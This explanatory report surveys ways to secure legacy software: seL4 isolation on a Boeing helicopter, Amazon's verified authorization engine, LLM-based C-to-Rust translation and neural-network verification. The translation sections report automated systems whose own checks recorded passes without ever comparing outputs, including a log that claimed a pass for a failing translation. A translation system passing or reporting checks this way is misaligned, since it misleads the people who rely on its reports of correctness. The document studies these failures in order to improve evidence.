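Instead of verifying all of their old code or starting again, owners can isolate the parts they do not trust, as SeKVM's developers did with Linux, so that a fault there cannot spread. They can also replace one important component with a verified one, or translate the code into a language whose compiler rejects the most dangerous errors. All these approaches have to preserve most of the system's behavior, even though nobody has written down exactly what that behavior is.

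### Confining old software on the Little Bird

The Little Bird is a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013 DARPA, the US military's research agency, hired professional attackers to break into it for the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. They gained enough control to crash the helicopter or send it wherever they liked. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes how engineers then reorganised the helicopter's software around seL4.

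The helicopter has two main computers. The flight computer flies the aircraft, while the mission computer communicates with the ground station and runs equipment such as the camera. The mission computer's software was originally one large application on Linux. In simplified form, the engineers changed it in four steps:

1. They moved the whole application, together with Linux, into a virtual machine on top of seL4. This added no security, but it made the next step possible.
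2. They split the application into compartments that could communicate only through a few narrow channels. One virtual machine handled the ground station and another handled navigation by camera. A small separate program gave both of them access to the network.
3. They rewrote the most critical functions, including ground communication and cryptography, to run directly on seL4 without Linux. For this they used Ivory, a language designed to prevent crashes and memory errors. The camera software stayed in its virtual machine.
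4. They worked out what an attacker could still do from each compartment. Someone who took over the network program could change or insert packets, but could not forge a command, because the ground station encrypts its traffic. Someone who took over the camera's virtual machine could send false data to the program that manages the mission, which checks the data before using it.

Boeing's engineers did most of this work, using tools from the research teams. In a system of this size, seL4's settings involve tens of thousands of objects and permissions. A tool called CAmkES generates these settings from a description of the compartments and channels, along with Isabelle proofs that the settings match the description, so the engineers did not have to write those proofs themselves.

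In February 2017 the attackers tried again, this time during a flight with a safety pilot on board. They had all the code and documentation, and the engineers had given them full administrator rights inside the camera's virtual machine. Rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter flew its course and the pilot never touched the controls.

The failed attack is good evidence that the compartments worked, because the attackers started from a much stronger position than a real intruder would. But it is not a proof about the whole helicopter, and the proofs left gaps. The CAmkES proofs of communication code covered only one kind of channel. The proof that the compartments are set up correctly at start-up covered a model of the start-up program, not its actual code. The argument from isolated compartments to a safe flight was informal. Nobody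 proved that the Ivory programs do the right thing, so a mistake in the check on camera data could still let false data through.

Isolation suits requirements of the form "this part must never affect that part". It helps much less if safety depends on many large components, or if the compartments change while the system runs. It also does not improve the old code. If a helicopter needed its camera to fly, isolating the camera software would stop a fault from spreading but would not keep the helicopter flying if that software failed.

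Splitting an old program can also break undocumented connections, such as a variable shared by two functions. The failure is usually easy to notice because a feature stops working. But an engineer who widens a channel between the parts to restore the feature may also give an attacker a way through, which may go unnoticed until someone exploits it.

### Replacing Amazon's authorization engine

Confining a component is not enough if its own answers have to be right. One such component is the authorization engine in Amazon's cloud business, which decides whether to allow each request for a customer's data. More than 200 services call it, over a billion times per second in total. Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues explain in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* that after the engine had been in use for about ten years, it was hard to be confident that a complex change would not disrupt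 customers.

Customers control access by writing rules. The engine's basic logic is short:

```
evaluate(rules, request):
    if a matching rule denies the request:    return "denied by a rule"
    if a matching rule allows the request:    return "allowed"
    otherwise:                                return "denied by default"
```

Most of the difficulty is in deciding whether a rule matches, which can involve wildcards, dates and network addresses.

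The team first considered proving the existing Java code correct, but the available tools handled its exceptions and mutable data structures poorly. The tools' specification languages were also too inflexible for the team to run a specification as a program and compare its answers with the old engine's. The team therefore wrote a new engine in Dafny and built a compiler to translate it into readable Java.

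To capture the old behavior, the team studied the Java code and its documentation and wrote an executable specification. They then ran the specification and the old engine on the same inputs. Random inputs were of little use because the engine denies nearly all of them immediately, so the team wrote generators that produce rules and requests likely to match. In about three person-months of testing, they found and corrected 13 differences. They also proved 52 general properties of the specification, for example that a rule denying a request always overrides one allowing it.

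Next they wrote a fast implementation and proved that it always gives the same answer as the specification. The specification for wildcards is a few simple cases, but running it could take exponential time. The implementation takes at most quadratic time, and about half of its 220 lines exist only for the proof. The whole engine has 2,751 lines of Dafny code, with 11,570 lines of specification and proof.

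At first, most changes to the code or the tools broke at least one proof, which delayed deployment by up to 14 days. The team made the proofs more stable by hiding definitions from the solver except where a proof needed them. This reduced the number of fragile proof conditions from 41 to 4, but it lengthened the proofs in the module that handles text from 300 lines to 1,100.

Throughout 2023 the new engine ran in the background on live requests while customers still got the old engine's answers. The team started with 0.1% of requests and gradually increased the share to 100%. They found seven more mismatches, all caused by the specification. In one, they had left milliseconds out of dates to keep the proofs simple, reasoning that a change to a rule takes seconds to spread through the cloud. But the old engine compared milliseconds, and this occasionally changed the answer.

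The eighth version returned the same results as the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests, about 12 days' worth at a billion per second. Amazon switched to it in early 2024 and kept the old engine running in the background for another month, and no differences appeared. The new engine is about three times as fast. The project took four years, and a third of the effort went into testing and validation.

The proof connects the new code to the specification, but only tests connect the specification to the old engine. The compiler that produces the Java code has also been tested but not proved correct. For Amazon, the tests are strong evidence, because a difference that didn't appear in 10¹⁵ real requests must be extremely rare in ordinary use. Few other owners could collect as much evidence. For example, a controller that shuts down a reactor in an emergency might never be needed, which would leave no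 live cases to compare.

Replacement works best for a component that has a narrow interface, handles plenty of real traffic and matters enough to justify the work. A faulty new version may give wrong answers without crashing. Customers will complain if they lose access, but they may never notice that strangers can see their data.

### Why cryptographic code is easier to replace

Chakarov and colleagues had to work out from code and documentation what their engine did, while most earlier verification projects implemented a published standard. One example is EverCrypt, a verified cryptographic library written in a language designed for proof and compiled to C. Firefox and the Linux kernel both use code from it.

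Some features of cryptographic code make it easier to replace. The standard for a hash function, for instance, specifies every bit of the output for every input. Correct implementations therefore always produce the same output, so users can't come to depend on a quirk in the old one's results. Cryptographic code is also fairly self-contained. According to Chakarov and colleagues, EverCrypt depends on few other libraries, whereas they had to write about 1,500 lines describing the Java library functions their engine uses.

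The new implementation can still differ from the old library where the standard leaves behaviour open, such as in speed, error codes or how it handles badly formed input. It might also take longer for some keys than for others, which would reveal something about the keys but would not show up when comparing its outputs with the old library's.

### Translating C into Rust

An owner who wants to protect a whole program rather than one component can translate it into a language such as Rust. The compiler guarantees that a program written entirely in safe Rust cannot misuse memory, and nobody has to write a specification or a proof. DARPA's *TRACTOR* describes a programme to automate the translation of old C code into Rust as good as a skilled developer would write. The programme started in June 2025 with six teams. In *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, Wallach (2026), who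 manages the programme, explains its motivation by citing an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines would cost $1 trillion, or $1,000 per line.

An older tool, C2Rust, translates C by fixed rules, but it copies C's pointers into `unsafe` code, where the compiler's guarantee no longer holds. *ORBIT* (2026) found that about 70% of the lines in C2Rust's output were unsafe, compared with about 0.1% for a system based on language models. However, a language model may change what the program does when translating it.

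It isn't always clear what "the same behavior" should mean. Wallach gives the example of a C program that checks a password, slightly simplified here:

```
char buffer[8];
int success = 0;
strcpy(buffer, argument);
if (buffer equals "s3cr8tpw")   success = 1;
if (success)                    print "Welcome!"
```

A long argument runs past the end of the buffer and can overwrite `success`, which lets in someone with the wrong password. Google's Gemini translated the program into Rust that compares the argument with the password, which is a better program but doesn't behave like the original.

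Requiring the two programs to agree only where the C standard defines the C program's behavior is too weak, because a Rust program that never let anyone in would count as a perfect translation. The correct password has eight characters, and C adds a zero byte to mark the end, so even the correct password overruns the buffer. The C program therefore prints nothing on every input for which the standard defines its behavior.

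MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which evaluates the TRACTOR teams, uses a more practical definition. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) takes the compiled C program as the reference, even where the C standard leaves its behavior undefined, although the automatic scoring skips tests known to involve undefined behavior. A translation passes if it matches the C program on all the benchmark's tests, and the paper claims no equivalence beyond that.

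### Proving that the translation matches

To prove that two versions are equivalent, an engineer gives both the same unknown input and asks a solver to look for a case in which they differ:

```
x = any input for which the C program's behavior is defined
check that rust(x) equals c(x)
```

Checking a Rust translation against the original C code is regression verification across two languages, so the engineer also has to define when a Rust data structure represents the same thing as a C one. The seL4 team related concrete and abstract states in much the same way.

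Few translation projects try to guarantee that their translations are correct. *Heimdall* (2026) describes one that does, for small programs that run inside the Linux kernel. According to Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR*, one of the TRACTOR teams is developing a separate tool, CLEAR, to do this for its own translations.

An equivalence check can also pass without checking anything. A system called VERT used the bounded model checker Kani to compare its translations with the original C. One of the translations it accepted was this:

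```
C:      return n * (2*n - 1)

Rust:   result = 0
        for i from 1 to n:    result = result + 2*i - 1
        return result
```

The Rust version computes n², so it returns 9 for n = 3, while the C version returns 15. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) found that the harness ran the Rust version on the fixed value 12 and the C version on 0 or 1, and never reached the line that compares them. None of the 90 passes that VERT recorded with Kani had reached that line. Comparing the two versions on 0 and 1 would still have missed this error, because both return 0 for 0 and 1 for 1.

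### What translation had achieved by late 2026

Most projects rely on tests. The first TRACTOR test set has 150 programs, most of which use C features that map fairly easily onto Rust. *ORBIT* reports that the six teams' success rates averaged 82.2% and ranged from 48.0% to 98.7%.

The second set has 80 projects and adds harder features, such as memory that a program allocates while running. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) reports that the Intel team's system, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced translations that passed every test for 73 of the 80 projects. The number rose to 75 when the system could also run tests during translation and try again after a failure.

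They then tried a much larger command-line program built on libgit2, which implements the version-control system Git, and deliberately gave the system no tests. It translated 112,000 lines of C into about 116,000 lines of safe Rust. Translating the 4,600 functions, data structures and variables cost about $2,500, or roughly 55 cents each. The result compiled and the `help` command worked, but other commands crashed immediately, including `git blame`, which shows who last changed each line of a file.

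One cause was that the program compared two memory addresses instead of the data stored there. The model had also left some file operations as empty stubs, which the compiler accepts. A developer working with an AI agent repaired these faults in eight hours for another $6.50. `git blame` then gave exactly the right output on Git's own repository, and the official benchmark ran without crashing. The work was very cheap compared with $1,000 per line, but these results don't show that the rest of the program is correct.

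The crashes also illustrate what safe Rust guarantees. The program was faulty, but it stopped in a controlled way and could not corrupt memory. When C code is translated to safe Rust, the compiler guarantees memory safety, but the translator has to find out what else has changed. Verifying the C code instead keeps the old behavior but requires a proof of memory safety.

Hassnain's results suggest that translators often fail to find out whether their Rust behaves like the original C. He ran the C and the published Rust translations from eleven systems on the same generated inputs, and found faulty translations from every system. Of the 160 defects he found, 93 caused wrong results or crashes on ordinary inputs. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 faulty translations, 81 of them without ever comparing the two programs on an input that would have exposed the fault. Another accepted translation,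 of the Unix command `tail`, printed the last three lines of a file when asked for the last three bytes. The system's log recorded a pass, but the translation failed one of the system's own tests when Hassnain reran them.

The true number of defects is probably higher, because Hassnain's tests caught only 20% to 91% of the bugs he planted, depending on the system. But some of the translations date from 2024, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes.

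Many of the differences are in details that the C programmers may never have thought about. Hassnain tested 149 translations by ACTOR, a system that works on DARPA's test programs, and found defects in 36. ACTOR had counted 26 of these as correct because they passed the hidden tests. About half of the defects involved reading numbers. C's standard functions accept a number with a leading space, while the usual Rust function rejects it. A script that has always passed numbers in that form would stop working after the switch, although the form was never documented as supported.

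Arithmetic can differ too. In a program that computes the contrast between two colours, *ORBIT* used Rust's single-precision power function, whereas C uses double precision. The results differed slightly, and the translation failed some of its tests. A program with coarser tests could have passed them and still returned slightly wrong numbers.

If C programs still need to call a translated library, it needs a wrapper that accepts C's pointers, and that wrapper usually has to be unsafe. Okhravi and colleagues describe a team that produced a safe Rust function and an unsafe wrapper, but the wrapper did all the work itself and never called the safe function.

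### Collecting better evidence

Since most failures come from inputs nobody tried, several teams use AI to write more tests. *Adversarial Agent Collaboration for Correctness Improvements of C to Safe Rust Translation* (2025) describes a system in which one agent translates the code and another looks for inputs on which the C and Rust versions behave differently. The translating agent can't edit the tests, so it has to fix the Rust.

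Arvinte and Cornelius had Claude Mythos Preview write tests for 68 C libraries. The median test set exercised 91% of a library's branches and cost $4.20. These tests worked as well during translation as tests written by experts, but none of the libraries had more than 3,500 lines. Hassnain recommends withholding some inputs from the translator and comparing every output on them, not just the exit code.

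Translation is most attractive where memory errors are the main danger and users would notice a wrong result. Wallach suggests starting with parsers, the code that reads files and messages from outside, because attackers can control their input. Translation is less suitable for firmware that depends on assembler or direct access to hardware, because that code can't be written entirely in safe Rust.

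Wallach writes that TRACTOR can succeed only if it convinces teams to abandon their old C code, and evidence that the new code is equivalent is harder to produce than the translation. Owners of a busy server could gather some of that evidence as Amazon did, by running both versions on live requests and switching only when their results match.

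## Estimating the cost and choosing between retrofit and rebuild

The owner of old code has to choose whether to prove, isolate or replace it before anyone knows how hard the work will be. Monate warned that nobody can reliably predict how long a complete proof will take, and the figures from finished projects support this. But the figures do show what makes a proof expensive and how much estimates can differ.

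### What makes a proof expensive

The property being proved usually affects the cost most. *Proof Engineering* (Klein, 2016) lists PolarSSL as a verified system alongside seL4 and CompCert, but PolarSSL's guarantee was much weaker. Cuoq expected to establish it in one person-month, compared with 20 or more person-years for seL4.

A larger program needs a longer proof, but how much longer depends on how much state its functions share. If every function can change the same data, each new function has to preserve every existing invariant, and every existing function has to preserve each new invariant. A team that is allowed to change the code can remove some of these dependencies, as the Tock team did. Otherwise the proof has to account for all of them.

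The machine model is mostly an initial cost because later proofs can reuse it, though owners of code for an unusual processor may have to pay for a new model. The proof can also be a one-time cost if the code rarely changes, but owners who change their code often will have to keep paying for proof work.

Huang and colleagues surveyed 32 verified systems in actual use. The last column of this table scales some of their figures to a component of 50,000 lines, as if effort grew in proportion to size:

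| System | Properties proved | Thousand lines | Person-years | Person-years for 50,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | functional correctness, security | over 10 | 31.2 | up to 156 |
| Sizewell B (nuclear power station) | functional correctness | 150 | 250 | 83 |
| SHOLIS (helicopter landings on ships) | functional correctness, security, timing and memory limits | 27 | 19 | 35 |
| mC2 | functional correctness, security | 6.5 | 2 | 15 |
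| iFACTS (air traffic control) | functional correctness, no run-time errors | 250 | over 50 | over 10 |
| Verve (operating system) | safety | 7.55 | 0.75 | 5 |
| Eurofighter Typhoon | functional correctness | 35 | 1.5 | 2 |

The results differ by a factor of more than 70. Some of this variation comes from differences in the software and tools, but projects also count lines and effort differently. The survey's figure for seL4 is higher than any total the seL4 team gave, probably because it includes later proofs. For the Quark browser, the survey gives 976,000 lines and 0.83 person-years. At that rate, 50,000 lines would take one person about two weeks. The line count probably includes the browser engine, which Quark isolates but does not verify.

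The survey also leaves out projects that never led to a usable system, so typical costs are probably higher than these figures suggest.

The effort needed per line of verified code varies widely between projects. According to Microsoft's *Project Everest*, the EverCrypt team produced 23,000 lines of verified C and 18,000 of verified assembler in roughly three person-years. That is about 17 times as many lines per person-year as the seL4 team verified, even counting only seL4's work on refinement proofs. But EverCrypt is new code written in a language designed for proof, and published standards already define what most of it should compute. A team verifying an old scheduler that has no specification should not expect the same speed.

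### How effort grows with size

Matichuk and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification*, looked for a way to predict the length of a proof. They analysed 15,018 lemmas, the intermediate theorems in a large proof, from seL4 and two other Isabelle projects. For each lemma, they measured the size of its statement, including the definitions it relies on. Proof length grew roughly with the square of that size, so a statement twice as large needed a proof about four times as long. Earlier research by some of the same people found that the time spent on a proof is roughly proportional to its length.

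Their result concerns the size of statements, not programs. The two sizes are related because a lemma about tightly connected code has to refer to much of the system's state. DemiMarie (2025), in *Formal verification techniques*, a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, goes further and says that the effort of interactive proof is quadratic in module size. DemiMarie also estimates that proving Linux would cost hundreds of billions of dollars or more, but gives no calculation.

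If effort did grow with the square of a module's size, dividing code into smaller modules could greatly reduce the total. Scaling up from seL4, which took 11 person-years for 8,700 lines, a single module of 50,000 lines would take about 363 person-years, while fifty independent modules of 1,000 lines each would take about seven in total. Real code would fall between these estimates because modules are rarely independent.

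Proofs written by agents may scale differently. In liblzma, the agents' proofs for a short function and a much longer one both had about 38 lines per basic statement, which suggests that proof length grows in proportion to the number of statements. Two functions are limited evidence, though, and most of that work concerned memory safety.

### Theorem's estimates

In 2026, Theorem, the firm that worked with Anthropic on the fuzz-test proofs, published cost estimates for much larger jobs. It estimated that proving OpenSSL, the most widely used encryption library, would cost about $220,000, or about $14 for each package that depends on it. It estimated $134 million for 95% of the machine code in Nix, a very large collection of open-source packages.

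For comparison, the seL4 project cost about $3.1 million at its team's figure of $362 per line. Theorem's price for OpenSSL, a far larger program, is a fourteenth of that total. At such prices, the proofs can hardly cover more than a property that applies to every program, such as freedom from crashes, because nobody has written specifications of what most Nix packages should do.

Theorem's estimates assume that the speed at which AI produces proofs doubles every two months, which is a 64-fold increase over a year. If speed doubled only every four months, it would rise eightfold, and work planned for a year from now would cost eight times as much as expected. Proof by agents did improve very quickly in 2026, but a few months of rapid growth are a weak basis for a long forecast. Theorem is well informed, but it also has a commercial interest in customers believing its forecast that large proofs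 will soon be affordable.

### Three budgets for a 50,000-line component

Suppose a company depends on 50,000 lines of old C that handle messages from the internet. About a tenth of the code makes security decisions, and engineers could separate that part behind a narrow interface. Assume that a person-year costs $200,000 and that a suitable machine model already exists.

**A full proof of the existing code's functional correctness** would take about 63 person-years, or $12.6 million, at seL4's rate of 11 person-years for 8,700 lines. The seL4 team expected the proof of a second kernel to take only six person-years, and at that rate the estimate falls to 34. But the effort could also be higher, because the 11 person-years leave out the specification, which the team wrote with little effort while designing the kernel. They also apply to code written to avoid whatever was hard to prove. For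 tangled legacy code, the quadratic estimate of 363 person-years suggests that a full proof may be impossible in practice.

**A crash-freedom proof by agents** would cost an estimated $420,000. Two engineers spend six months preparing entry points, reviewing assumptions and fixing bugs, for a total of one person-year, somewhat less than Amazon's team spent on its 171 harnesses. The computing estimate is Theorem's entire $220,000 figure for OpenSSL, a much larger program. This is the least certain number, but even if it were ten times as high, the total would be about a fifth of the cost of the full proof.

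**A verified replacement for the critical tenth.** SeKVM's developers spent three person-years dividing KVM and verifying a core of 3,800 lines. At that rate, 5,000 lines would take about four person-years. If comparing the new code with the old takes a third of the total effort, as testing and validation did in Amazon's authorization project, the total rises to six person-years, or $1.2 million. Agents could probably reduce the cost of the proofs, but they would help less with finding out which of the old code's behaviors customers rely on.

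| | Full proof | Crash-freedom proof | Replacement of the critical tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines covered | 50,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Person-years | 63 | 1, plus computing | 6 |
| Cost | $12.6 million | $0.4 million | $1.2 million |
| Wrong results still possible | only if the specification or an assumption is wrong | anywhere | mainly in the other 45,000 lines |

The cheaper options leave out most of what the full proof would establish, so the company can't choose on cost alone. But these options complement each other. For about $1.6 million, an eighth of the price of the full proof, the company could replace the part that makes security decisions and have agents prove that the rest never crashes. That would be the better choice for many owners, but a poor one if a wrong result from any of the remaining 45,000 lines could do serious harm.

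### Keeping a proof up to date

These budgets cover only the first version. In 2009, the seL4 team reported on changes it had made to the kernel during the project. A new system call that combined a few existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a week to verify. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces took another 1.5 to 2 person-years of proof.

In a much smaller change, the designers added a single-use permission to speed up replies to messages. This affected less than 5% of the code, but it broke invariants about how the kernel creates and deletes permissions. Repairing the proof took about one person-year, or 17% of the effort spent on it until then. If one change to the 50,000-line component took the same share of its 63 person-years, it would require almost 11 person-years. Even a small patch can therefore take a lot of work to verify, so an owner should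 look at which invariants the planned changes would affect.

Amazon limits what it proves about its C library, which keeps maintenance low. The bounded model checker reruns the harnesses on every proposed change, and an engineer has to intervene only if a check fails or an interface changes. Amazon's proofs of its authorization engine are much stronger, and at first they broke often enough to delay deployment.

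The method carries over to other compilers and languages, as Leip points out, but a proof about a compiled program needs repair after every release. For the component above, suppose agents could repair the proof each time for a tenth of the $220,000 budgeted for computing the first one. With monthly releases, a year of repairs would cost $264,000, more than that original budget. If each repair cost a hundredth of the budget instead, the yearly total would be only $26,400.

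It is still unclear which of these is closer to the truth, because the quick repair of the liblzma proofs during development is little evidence of how repairs would go over years of releases. An owner who expects frequent changes should ask for evidence about proof repairs before paying for a binary proof, or choose source-code checks that developers can rerun themselves.

### The case for rebuilding

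Advocates of building for proof argue that the right language can make most of the proof automatic. *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) presents Cogent, a language whose compiler turns a program into C and also generates a specification in Isabelle and a proof that the C code meets it. The specification looks almost the same as the original program. People still have to prove that the program does what they want, but they can reason about clean functions instead of the C pointers that a retrofit has to start from.

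A proof can also let programmers write faster code. They usually avoid intricate optimisations in security software because mistakes are hard to see. Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptography library written entirely by language models, uses them. Every algorithm is in assembler, for six families of processor, and comes with Lean proofs that it computes the right result and that its running time doesn't reveal secrets. The developers can let the models optimise as aggressively as they like, because the proof would fail if an optimisation changed the result.

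AI is writing more and more new code, and Kleppmann would rather have it prove that code correct than have people review it. If a company is going to have AI rewrite a component for other reasons, asking for a proof at the same time adds relatively little work.

The main problem with rebuilding is adoption. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* warns that even finished verified code may find no users. The developers of Verified Garbage have partly addressed this by making their library work with rustls, a Rust library for encrypted connections, so programs that use rustls can switch without being rewritten. Switching to a new kernel or database is not as easy.

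### The case for retrofitting

People who verify existing code stress urgency. Anthropic argues that AI can now find and exploit bugs in ordinary software so easily that standard defenses no longer suffice. If that is right, code already running on millions of machines needs protection sooner than anyone could replace it. A proof about that code, or a bug fix that comes out of attempting one, reaches users through a normal update.

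A retrofit can also be useful before it is finished. Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods* draws on the company's experience with clients and advises that proof projects have to deliver value early, in small steps. Research grants paid for many famous proofs, so those projects did not have to do this. Trying to verify existing code tends to fit the advice, since each failed proof may expose a bug that matters today. A replacement is of little use to its owner until it is good enough to switch to.

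The argument is weaker for large programs. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends that funders who want safer projects choose widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines and plan from the start how people will adopt the result. It treats programs of more than a million lines as a high-risk bet that AI will improve. Anthropic's 123 libraries loosely fit the safer category because each proof covers one modest program and one way of using it.

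### Whether cheap proof closes the gap

Designing a system for proof from the start used to have two advantages over a retrofit. The code was easier to prove, and people wrote the specification while they still knew what they wanted the code to do. Agents that write proofs weaken the first advantage much more than the second, because they can work through awkward code that no person would have the patience for.

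How much work agents save depends on where the effort went before. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) holds that the bottleneck was always the human work of constructing proofs, and cites seL4's 200,000 lines of proof as an example. The team that tried to retrofit proofs to PikeOS had concluded that the bottleneck was specification. Both accounts are plausible, because the seL4 team decided what its kernel should do and then needed years to prove that it did, while the PikeOS team had to work out what a finished kernel was supposed to do. Agents therefore save more of the work on a project like seL4 than on one like PikeOS, unless the retrofit aims only at a property that needs no new specification.

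The gap in difficulty between retrofitting and rebuilding has narrowed a great deal for crash freedom. For functional correctness, a retrofit is harder mostly because someone has to work out what the existing code was meant to do. A compatible replacement requires the same work, as Amazon's engineers found when they had to copy the old engine's treatment of milliseconds. Owners can skip that work only if they are free to change the system's behavior.

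Even a new system with a published standard can end up with a wrong specification. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026), part of a public dispute with the company Cryspen, describes such a mistake in Cryspen's verified cryptography library. The library implements ML-KEM, a method of agreeing on a secret key, designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. The formal specification had computed a different function from the one in the official US standard since its first version in August 2024. The project had configured the proof tool to accept the relevant module without checking it, but its status page listed the module as verified. Attempting the proof would probably have exposed the mismatch between code and specification, but the proof would have succeeded if the code had contained the same mistake.

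Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about cheap proof but says the label "formally verified" gives him little confidence, because people use it for so many different things. He says people used to ask how to prove a given property and now ask what they can prove about a given system. This change is risky for buyers of retrofits, because the properties that are easiest to prove automatically may not be the ones whose failure would hurt them.

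A fair test of the two approaches would give two equally skilled teams the same component, specification and tools, then have one team verify the existing code while the other rebuilds it. None of the projects compared here did this. Amazon's team rejected a retrofit of its authorization engine after looking at the available tools, so nobody knows what it would have cost. The work on Tock comes closest, because the same tool checked the memory protection before and after a redesign and needed far less time afterwards, but that time doesn't include the team's work.

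### Choosing for a particular system

If memory errors are the main danger and the code already has good fuzz tests, a crash-freedom retrofit is the natural first step. It costs little, doesn't disrupt users, and finds bugs worth fixing whatever the owner decides later. If wrong answers are the main danger, a small component with a narrow interface is a good candidate for replacement. A large component with heavily shared state is poorly suited to either retrofit or replacement, so its owner should first check whether isolation can shrink the part that must be correct.

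A full proof of old code makes sense mainly when the code is small and stable and replacing it would be unusually risky or slow. Device firmware that has already gone through an expensive certification might qualify.

Because published rates vary so much, an owner should run a trial before committing to a large budget. A team could take 2,000 lines, including one of the worst functions, write the specification, attempt the proof, and then make a typical change to the code, recording how much time each step takes. If the proof takes most of the time, better agents may soon lower the cost, but waiting for cheaper proofs will not help much if the team spends most of its time arguing about what the code should do.

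## Verifying a trained neural network or training one to be verified

The choice between verifying an existing system and building one to be verified also arises for neural networks. A network is a program made mostly of additions and of multiplications by fixed numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets the weights by starting from random values and adjusting them repeatedly until the network gives good answers on a large set of examples. The trained network resembles legacy code. It works, at least on the examples, but it has no formal specification and was not designed to be easy to verify.

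*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) draws almost the same contrast for transformers, the type of network behind language models. It proposes designing or modifying transformers so that claims about how they work become easier to state and check, whereas researchers usually study a transformer by reverse-engineering it after training.

Networks are in some ways easier to verify than old code. Each operation has a simple meaning, with no pointers or undefined behavior to model. No programmer wrote the weights, so nobody has to guess what a programmer meant by them. And if a feature of the network gets in the way of a proof, the owner can retrain the network with a penalty on that feature, whereas the Tock team had to redesign its memory protection by hand.

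But the lack of an author also leaves no obvious way to divide a proof about a network into parts. Someone verifying ordinary code can usually work out what a function is for and write a contract for it, but in a network only the whole has a known purpose.

### Proving the range of a tiny network

Most of the difficulty comes from a simple operation called ReLU. ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. This network has one input and two ReLU units:

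```
f(x) = ReLU(x) - ReLU(x - 1)          for x from 0 to 2
```

Suppose the output sets how far a valve opens and must stay between 0 and 1. Range analysis finds that the first term is between 0 and 2 and the second is between 0 and 1, so the computed range for their difference is −1 to 2, which is too wide to prove the property. The analysis doesn't account for both terms depending on the same `x`. Astrée at first raised false alarms about `x - 0.2 * x` for the same reason.

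Splitting the input range at 1 solves the problem, because each ReLU then becomes a plain linear expression:

```
x from 0 to 1:     f(x) = x - 0        = x      between 0 and 1
x from 1 to 2:     f(x) = x - (x - 1)  = 1      exactly 1
```

The split was necessary because `x - 1` can be negative or positive in the original range, which makes the second unit undecided. The first unit is decided because `x` is never negative. Each undecided unit gives two cases, so n of them can give 2ⁿ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Many combinations may be impossible, but a verifier has to determine which.

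Modern tools therefore try to avoid splitting. They enclose each undecided unit between two straight lines and keep track of how the lines depend on the input:

```
x - 1  <=  ReLU(x - 1)  <=  x / 2     for x from 0 to 2
```

The first unit equals `x`, so subtracting these limits from `x` shows that f(x) is at least x / 2 and at most 1. This proves the property without splitting any units. In a larger network, the gaps between the lines add up from layer to layer, so the tool has to split some units.

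### From collision avoidance to the 2026 competition

*Reluplex* (2017) applied such reasoning to ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. ACAS Xu uses 45 small networks, each with about 13,000 parameters, 300 ReLU units and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains how the Reluplex solver works. Apart from its ReLUs, a network is linear arithmetic, which solvers handle easily, so Reluplex starts with the linear part and splits a ReLU into cases only when it cannot make progress otherwise. This let it handle networks about ten times as large as earlier methods could.

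ACAS Xu was a favourable case because its inputs have a physical meaning, so people could write down what the networks should do. For example, if another aircraft is close and approaching from the left, the advice should be a strong right turn. Nobody has written a formula for which arrays of pixels show a dog, so for image classifiers researchers usually prove local robustness instead. This means that the network's answer for a given image stays the same however the pixels change within a small limit. Like freedom from crashes, this property is defined the same way for every program of its kind and leaves out most of what the program is meant to do.

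Researchers in the field have held a yearly competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results from July 2026. The main track had 3,373 questions, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The smallest networks had about 100 parameters and the largest had 138 million. ACAS Xu was still included, but the tools had only six hours for its 186 questions, or just under two minutes per question.

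The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the questions, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The second-place tool, vibecheck, answered 3,108. Two researchers had produced it in two months using Claude Code.

Participants propose the questions and vote on which belong in the main track, so these results don't mean that verifiers can handle 94% of networks in use. Difficulty also depends less on the number of parameters than on how many units the permitted inputs leave undecided. One family of test networks has up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs.

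The answers are also less trustworthy than a proof that Isabelle has checked. A tool doesn't have to supply a proof when it reports that a property holds, and the organisers count the answer as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. They recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for the fourth-placed tool, one for α,β-CROWN and none for vibecheck. The organisers want to require proofs in the long term.

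The simple meaning of a network also has an exception, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while a computer rounds the result of each operation. Two correct programs that run the same network can therefore give slightly different outputs. The organisers ran every counterexample on one fixed version of the software, but this only makes the result repeatable. A proof about exact numbers can still be wrong about the network on a particular machine, much as Bentley's proof was wrong about Java.

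### Training for easier proofs

The valve network could have had different weights and still behaved identically:

```
g(x) = 1 - ReLU(1 - x)                for x from 0 to 2
```

This gives the same output as `f` for every permitted input, but here range analysis works immediately, because the ReLU is between 0 and 1 and so the output is too. Certified training steers a network towards weights like these. For each training example, the program computes bounds on the network's output over a whole region around the example, and adds a penalty if the bounds allow a wrong answer. Developers can also penalise undecided units directly, since each one may force the verifier to split the problem into cases.

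Kaulen used certified training to produce six image classifiers for the competition, then ran α,β-CROWN on each with 10,000 test images and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The following table shows four of the classifiers. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are standard collections of small photographs whose pixel values run from 0 to 255.

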